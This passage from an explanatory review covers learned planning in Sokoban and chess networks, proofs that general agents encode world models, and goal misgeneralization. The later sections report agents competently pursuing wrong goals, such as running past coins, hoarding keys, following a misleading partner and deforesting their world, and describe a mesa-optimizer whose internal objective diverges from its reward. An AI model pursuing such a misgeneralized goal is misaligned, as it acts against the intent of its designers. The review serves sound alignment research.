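Edits to the box directions moved the box in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck, which the network did not make. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same two measures. So on hard levels, the plan that drives behaviour is mostly about the boxes.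 The agent's route had looked at least as important in Bush and colleagues' levels, probably because they had designed half of them around a choice between two paths for the agent.

### What the network does with extra time

If the network improves a plan step by step, its plan should get better while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Across 1,000 levels, the plan read by the probes predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy during the wait.

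They also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps of early training, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved if it first waited five steps. The two measures rose together, and waiting reliably helped only once the plans were well formed. Many things improve during training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it is what one would expect if the agent used the waiting time to plan.

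Waiting six steps raised the success rate of Taufeeque and colleagues' agent by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only when it waited, it had otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Waiting seems to help mainly by preventing an early push that makes the level unsolvable.

The same agent had a habit of walking in small circles without touching a box, even though every step cost it some reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured the circling because it gave the network time to compute. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level. The agent's plans were less accurate than usual when a circle began, and they improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.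 When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps spent standing still, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

This is better evidence for planning than the 4.7% gain alone. A heuristic might happen to work better after a delay, but it is hard to see why an agent without an unfinished plan would accept a penalty for waiting.

### How the network builds a plan

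Taufeeque and colleagues were less confident that their agent searched. They used "search" to mean generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the one with the highest value. They found neither a stored value for each plan nor any sign that the network held competing plans at the same time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later studied the same network and found a mechanism for choosing between plans. The researchers read the plan without probes by inspecting all 96 channels across the network's three layers. Each channel stores one number per square, and they found that 59 channels hold parts of planned paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

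A test of the classification erased the information that the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing the stored information in a random 37 of them still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds its paths with small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, that it applies in the same way at every square. For example, if a box is on the first square of a row and a target is on the sixth, the network starts by activating "push right" on the first and fifth squares. One kernel copies the activity forward to the second square, and another copies it backward to the fourth. After another pass, the two parts meet on the third square and form a continuous path. (This simplifies the timing, since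 the real network can extend a path by several squares in one pass.) Other kernels let a path turn, but they have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue straight ahead.

If there is a wall on the fourth square, the network puts a negative number there. The backward kernel that would have extended the path instead carries the negative number towards the box, cancelling "push right" along the way. This amounts to backtracking and allows another route to be found. When two routes from the same box remain, their channels suppress each other, and only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level they built with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

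The kernels resolve the earlier doubt about competing plans and give the best evidence for the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions. They contain the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right unless something blocks it. This rule is part of a transition function, so the network has a narrow, implicit world model. The numbers on the paths also work somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them.

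These values don't quite match the reward the network was trained on. The reward slightly penalizes every step, but longer paths don't have lower activity. The network usually picks the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned planner's internal objective can differ from its reward.

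Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to get the agent to solve a much larger level. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, but multiplying the strength of its plan extension kernels by 1.4 let it keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 × 40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

### A chess network that looks ahead

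The best-known result of this kind outside Sokoban concerns Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move.

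This network's developers trained it by supervised learning on the results of tree searches guided by an earlier version of Leela. The Sokoban agents, which are sometimes mentioned alongside it, learned by model-free reinforcement learning instead. The tree searches tried out moves on a simulated board, so an explicit model of chess helped to produce every training example. The network had to learn to give, in a single pass, the answer that a planner had reached by searching. This is evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without a built-in search, but little evidence about whether one would learn to from reward alone.

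Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not. Each had one winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They asked whether the network's choice of the first move depended on the third.

They first made a small change to the position that altered the best move. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the changed position, a technique called activation patching. In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, among the squares where no large effect was expected, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

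They also found a connection that carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

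Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead but did not claim that the network searches, because they had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions.

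But look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layor had the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was working as usual, and in 97% of the puzzles the network's estimate of who would win favoured the correct move over the one it chose.

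Most of the winning moves in these puzzles were part of a sacrifice, and the later layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers altered the activity of a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search that generates the training examples would nearly always have chosen the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the failures. The network had apparently learned a general preference for safe play that can outweigh a correct calculation. Predicting what a network will do therefore requires knowing what else influences its choice, in addition to finding a planning mechanism.

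### Evidence from other environments

Sokoban and chess are fully visible and have exact rules. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues put model-free agents in ForageWorld, a world of 96 × 96 squares where an agent sees only a small area around itself and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Agents with a recurrent network first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. The researchers also trained linear decoders to test whether an agent's future positions could be read from its memory.

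This behaviour looks like planning, but the evidence for planning is much weaker than in Sokoban. A future position may be readable from the network just because the agent is already walking in that direction, and the main evidence does not include edits to the network that change a plan. Some of the agents were trained to report their position as well as to earn reward. Without this training they did worse in large arenas, so reward alone did not produce all of their skill.

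*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the value function of a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers made four versions of each recorded situation, with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The value function gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The agent also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one, which it cannot usefully eat, in 99.3% of cases.

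Naderi and colleagues show that the value function has learned which combinations of things lead to reward and applies this across randomly generated maps, and they conclude that it contains a world model. But a plain table of values, which holds no world model, would pass the same test after enough experience, because a state with both a diamond and the right pickaxe is worth more. The test measures knowledge of what is valuable, and a further test would be needed to show that the agent can predict consequences or use those predictions to plan.

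Conversely, an agent with an explicit model can perform well even when the model predicts poorly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn a model to predict how their internal state will change. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and compared its predictions with the internal states the agent computed from what actually happened. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, both agents could earn high rewards even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. They suggest that the policy and value networks may have learned some of the missing predictive information themselves.

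Their study also shows that accurate probes for the current state are no evidence that an agent can predict. They started with a perfect simulator of the pole and cart and added errors to its predictions of the next state. Probes could still read the current state perfectly, but a planner that relied on the simulator earned less and less reward. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by probing for future events.

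### How general the learned planning is

The Sokoban network's design helped it plan. It stores its memory as a grid that matches the board, and it updates each square from the squares nearby. A push in Sokoban also moves a box to a neighbouring square, so a rule such as "pushing right moves the box one square right" is easy for a kernel to learn. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of the levels. The chess network's design helped in a similar way. It handles each square separately, and its input includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move.

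Some evidence suggests that planning does not depend on this exact design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network that has no memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan in a ResNet influenced its moves. But these networks still process images square by square, and the simplified Pac-Man is also played on a grid. ForageWorld gives a better indication of how well a less specialized memory would work, but the evidence there is mostly behavioural. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

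A more basic limitation is that the two concepts describe what the agent is going to do. Knowing that a box will leave a square to the right is different from knowing what would happen if the agent pushed it up instead. A network with only the first kind of information would have trouble when its policy had to change. Wan and colleagues saw a similar problem in the two-step model they tested, whose predictions still reflected its old route.

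The plan extension kernels also compute routes that the agent does not take. Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play, and showed examples of it forming new plans. This resembles a revaluation test for changed routes, which a stored list of moves would fail. However, the agent could see the new walls, and the rules of movement stayed the same. If boxes began to slide across the floor until they hit something, the kernels would predict the wrong square. A planner with a separate model could correct that model after watching one box slide, but the agent could not simply correct its kernels, because they are part of the network's fixed weights.

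By a reasonable definition, the Sokoban agent therefore plans, using a model that covers little beyond moving around and pushing boxes. It didn't need a broader model because it had only one kind of goal. A theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must learn a model of their environment, but it concerns agents that can pursue many different goals.

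## The proof that general agents encode a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals, and does reasonably well at all of them compared with the best possible agent, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to each action. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained. For such agents, the result contradicts a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by looking at its surroundings whenever it needs to know something, without storing a description of how they work.

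### Assumptions and the error bound

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can always see the current state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so the agent can never do anything irreversible. (Sokoban, with its irreversible pushes, breaks this rule, so the theorem would not cover a Sokoban agent even if it had many goals.)

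The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals combine these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. Both sequences have three sub-goals, so the depth is 3.

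The agent's policy $\pi$ takes the goal as an input, along with everything that has happened so far, and always gives the same action for the same inputs. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The failure rate $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and $n$ is the greatest depth at which this limit holds. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

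$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, an agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50% of the time.

Write $p$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem states that anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

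$$|\hat{p} - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$), the error is at most about 0.35 when the goal depth $n$ is 5, a bound too loose to be much use, and at most 0.10 when $n$ is 51. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the guarantee extends to goals of depth 201. At $\delta = 0.9$, where the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, a depth of 2,001 lowers the bound to 0.05.

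The bound is 0 for transitions that always happen or never happen, so the policy reveals those exactly. The policy is much less informative about rare events. If $p$ is 0.001, the error for a perfect agent with $n = 201$ can be about 0.003, three times the probability itself. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the guarantee, so an agent can be very capable by this definition without accounting for unlikely accidents.

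### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be achieved and seeing which one it picks.

Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3, and that we want to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. We pick a number $k$ and give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can push first and then have the door open on *at most* $k$ of ten attempts, or wait first and then have the door open on *more than* $k$ of ten. The agent has to return to the closed door after each attempt. The first action only shows which alternative it has chosen.

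The agent can always get back to the door, and there is no deadline. The most it can do is keep returning and pushing, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution:

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Perfect agent begins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wait |
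| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

The agent switches at $k = 3$, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The exact match is a coincidence, since any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same choices. More attempts would narrow this range.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but only if the two alternatives are about equally likely. With $\delta = 0.4$, it could push at $k = 2$, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.2. It could not push at $k = 1$, because 0.15 is below the required 0.51. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

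A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt adds two (a push and its result) and the opening move adds one. In general, a goal with $N$ attempts has depth $2N + 1$.

Richens and colleagues also state that the error scales as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$ for nearly perfect agents and deep goals. The derivation in their appendix supports this rate, but only when $\delta$ is small and $Np(1-p)$ is large, which excludes rare transitions unless $N$ is very large. For $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 attempts, the appendix formula gives an error of about 0.03, compared with 0.05 from the general bound. Only a perfect agent keeps the faster $1/n$ rate as $n$ grows, because the $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ term eventually dominates at any fixed failure rate above 0.

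### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then recovered a transition function from each agent's choices, using a simpler procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The table gives the average error over ten agents for each amount of experience.

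| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound was meaningless. The recovered model was still fairly accurate, because the agents did well on average.

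However, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the recovery procedure used only the resulting choices. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including such errors, which probably explains why increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made so little difference. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it provides no evidence about what model-free training produces.

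The method would also be difficult to scale. The number of transitions to check grows with the square of the number of states, and each transition needs its own series of queries. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to check this way.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound rules out nothing at $n = 1$, so it leaves open whether agents with only immediate goals need a model. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. They prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy does not constrain any transition probability.

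If a door is equally likely to open when pushed or pulled, an agent that always pushes is optimal whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. A myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so we can't infer from its choices how likely that action is to work. An agent with longer goals has to compare different numbers of successes and failures, and these comparisons depend on the probability that the action works.

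The result means that good performance on immediate goals is no evidence that an agent has a world model. A myopic agent could still have an excellent model and use it only for those goals.

### Encoding a model without using it

Richens and colleagues say their result shows that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. A model-free algorithm could still produce an agent that meets their conditions, but the theorem implies that this agent would contain a world model. So knowing whether a sufficiently general agent was trained with a model-based or model-free method does not help predict whether it has a world model.

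The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent only looks up its actions in a table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. It would be a perfect agent, with $\delta = 0$, and we could recover the 0.3 by asking it about the door. Yet it would choose actions without predicting their consequences. The table contains the model in the sense that its entries determine it, but the agent has no procedure for extracting it.

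No real agent could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows very fast with depth. A working agent has to compress its knowledge, and combining a compact model with planning would be a natural way to do it. This makes planning plausible in a very general agent, but it is an argument about efficiency and not part of the proof. Experiments that edit a network's internal activity, like those on Sokoban, provide better evidence that it uses a plan.

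In a revaluation test, the lookup agent might be told to avoid a room it used to seek. That is a new goal, and the theorem assumes that the agent handles new goals well. But the proof also assumes that the environment stays fixed. If someone oils the hinges and the door now opens 90% of the time, the agent's table still contains the answers for 30%. An agent can therefore encode an accurate model and still fail a test for changed routes, because nothing connects new evidence about the door to its other choices.

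Richens and colleagues also note that an agent might know its environment well but plan badly, and so fail too many goals for the theorem to apply. A probe of its internal activity might still find a world model. The proof also rests on the assumption that the agent pursues the goals it is given, so it does not cover agents that have learned a wrong goal.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. People often cite this as proof that anything good at controlling its environment has a model of it.

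The mathematics supports much less. Richens and colleagues explain that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, even if the response is the same for every state. A valve welded in one position would therefore count as a model if that position were best under all conditions. In a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics have also objected to the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

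Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the claim using a different definition of a model. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently in response to what it senses. This holds for a thermostat or an organism regulating its own temperature. But the beliefs may be trivial. An observer could interpret the welded valve as believing only that the system is somewhere in its safe range, and this belief would never change. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer supplies the interpretation and another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

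The 2025 theorem about general agents avoids both problems. It applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, which excludes a welded valve, and it yields estimates of the transition probabilities that anyone can compare with the real ones.

### Agents that adapt to changed environments

An earlier theorem covers changes in the environment, which the result about general agents leaves out. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with one objective that has to make good decisions after many different changes to the process that generates its data. Each change is a "local intervention", which alters one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain.

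Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To assess these patients correctly from the start, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent with low regret after all such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its objective. Regret is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret. If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions determine the model exactly in almost all environments.

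The proof resembles the one with the door. The researchers imagine mixing two interventions in different proportions and finding the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. These switching points reveal the probabilities and which variables influence which.

The 2024 theorem comes closer to describing an agent that would pass a test for changed routes, since the agent has to adjust to a new environment without trial and error. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which excludes most of reinforcement learning. A diagnosis meets this condition because naming a disease does not change what the patient has, but a step through a maze violates it. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the restriction, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan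 extended the result in 2025 to sequential decisions that do affect the environment.

Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a boiler's pressure and its warning light change within the same time step. A transition function gives the probability of each combination, which is enough for planning as long as nobody tampers with the boiler. It does not show whether the pressure controls the light or the reverse, which an agent needs to know if somebody tapes over the sensor and the light stays off. We therefore cannot predict which changes an agent can handle just from knowing that it contains a world model.

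### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that agents never choose at random and that they see the whole state. Both assumptions are unrealistic for many agents, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them.

For agents that choose at random, the new proof is based on which opening move is more probable. It requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would pursue the better one half the time. That agent would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The bound is also looser. For $p = 0.5$, 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.4, the maximum error is about 0.12, compared with 0.06 for an agent that never randomizes.

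The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. The proof relies on the lack of a deadline. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random, and it will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as needed. Its chance of success is therefore the same as if it could tell the states apart. It only has to get the first choice right, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens.

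Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the set-up. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The theorem applies only if the agent performs well, and it doesn't explain how a blind agent could have learned the probability. Whether realistic agents with limited senses and time must encode a world model remains largely open.

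A third result in the paper is more useful in practice. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, like those in the 20-state experiment. The goal about ten attempts at the door, by contrast, joins 1,024 sequences of successes and failures when written out in full. We could instead give the agent a choice between the door opening once and staying shut three times in a row, then repeat the test with four times in a row. At $p = 0.3$, one opening is less likely than three failures (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). These two choices place $p$ between 0.28 and 0.32.

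For agents with failure rates below 0.5 that never randomize, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the general bound of the original theorem. Longer runs allow finer comparisons, and each extra success changes the probability so much that a moderate failure rate barely affects them. However, the agent has to choose sensibly between events that are both almost impossible. Thirty openings in a row have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, and it is hard to imagine training an agent to respond to the difference between two such goals.

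### Guarantees for only some transitions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent could meet the original guarantee for very deep goals. Suppose that an agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent on some goal. Now ask it to achieve that goal many times in a row, returning to the start each time. After seven repetitions it succeeds less than half as often as the best agent, and after 22 less than a tenth as often. With enough repetitions it violates any failure rate below 1. Lu and colleagues prove this for every imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. (Their proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition just as it would handle the goal alone.)

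This weakens the claim that deep goals can compensate for a high failure rate, though it does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. To succeed even half as often as the best agent at a goal that requires 100 successful repetitions of a task, an agent has to do 99.3% as well on each one. An agent that meets a loose guarantee for very deep goals must therefore already be close to perfect on the shorter goals they contain. The guarantee must also hold for the agent's worst goal, so one badly understood part of the environment can break it, even if the agent never needs to go there.

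Lu and colleagues therefore check transitions one at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability. They ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r + 1$ successes in $N$ attempts. A perfect agent switches where $p$ is close to $(r+1)/(N+1)$. If the agent's choices pass the check, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

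for failure rates below 0.5. With $p = 0.5$, 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.037, compared with 0.053 from the original theorem. But the second term does not shrink as the number of attempts grows. By 300 attempts the older bound is tighter again, provided that the agent still meets the older and more demanding guarantee.

The check needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. It can therefore confirm that an agent's behaviour fits a known fact about the environment, but it cannot reveal facts that only the agent has learned. Extracting such knowledge from capable agents was one of the uses Richens and colleagues had hoped for.

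Lu and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent took a nearly optimal path to the key and then to the door. It behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model learned from limited experience, so the result shows that the check can locate gaps in a model that is known to exist.

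The method also cannot show why an agent performs poorly where a transition fails the check. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. An agent that misunderstands the door may therefore make the same choices as one that understands it but plans badly.

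## Whether the split predicts goal misgeneralization

The theorems about general agents assume that an agent pursues the goals it receives, and this assumption fails in goal misgeneralization. The first experiments to demonstrate this failure used only model-free agents, although planners may seem more prone to it because their reward estimates can be wrong while their predictions are right.

### Coins, cheese and keys

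Langosco and colleagues trained all their video-game agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model-free actor-critic algorithm. Each agent was a network that turned the pixels of the current frame into an action, with no memory of earlier frames. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then tested it on altered levels without further training.

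In CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, the coin was worth 10 points and lay against the right-hand wall throughout training. During testing, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw score can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right and sometimes jumped. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a replication with another algorithm in which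 making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. The coin may still have had some influence, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it less often than their baseline for an agent that could not see it.

In the first of two maze experiments, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

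In the second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer intended, because nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

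These results show that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal without a model-based algorithm. The agents may still have been planning, because nobody checked their networks for learned planning, which researchers later did with the Sokoban agents. Langosco and colleagues write that the failure does not require a learned internal search, but their experiments do not test this.

Whether an agent counts as competent is also partly a matter of judgement. The formal criterion, which compares a goal-seeking explanation of behaviour with a fixed-policy one, takes too much computation for a game like CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues checked it in a small grid world, using routes they had scripted themselves. The criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent, and 0.067 for a route that wandered until it stumbled on a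 memorized path.

### A wider set of systems

*Goal Misgeneralization* adds cases with different kinds of training and different changes at test.

| System | Training | What changed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collecting apples among monsters | V-MPO, a model-free actor-critic algorithm | Episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 25 | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
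| Agent chopping trees | V-MPO, without a separate test phase | The agent became good at chopping | Cut down nearly every tree |
| Agent visiting coloured spheres in a 3D world | Reinforcement learning, plus a task of predicting its partner's relative position | Its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order | Followed the partner |
| Gopher, a language model | No reinforcement learning; ten examples in the prompt | Sums contained no unknown variables | Asked for the value of a number |

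In the monster game, an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one for each collision with a monster, and gets nothing for shields themselves. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes has little chance to learn that shields later become useless. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

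The tree world changed only because of the agent's own actions. Trees grow back more slowly when few are left, but an agent that is still bad at chopping never makes them scarce, so chopping more always earns it more reward. Once the agent became skilled, it usually deforested its world and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In a version where the growth rate could fall to zero, the trees never grew back.

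The sphere agent gives the best evidence that competence can make a wrong goal worse. It had trained with a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly, although its inputs included its rewards. It scored far below an agent moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and incurred very little penalty.

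Gopher shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning of either kind. In each of its ten examples, the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When the researchers then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that InstructGPT's detailed advice on shoplifting was a case of goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

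Researchers deliberately produced the failure in most of these examples. The examples show that model-free training does not protect against it, but they provide little evidence about how often it happens or whether planners are more prone to it.

### Where a wrong goal can sit

An agent's design does affect where to look for the error. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet as their example of a planner. It learns to estimate the current state and to predict the next state and the reward, and it searches for the actions with the highest total predicted reward. If PlaNet were trained on CoinRun with the coin always by the wall, its reward model might predict a high reward for the wall. A researcher could check by comparing the predicted rewards for a coin in the open and a bare wall. In planners that search to a fixed depth and then use a value function to score the states they reach, that function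 could contain a similar error.

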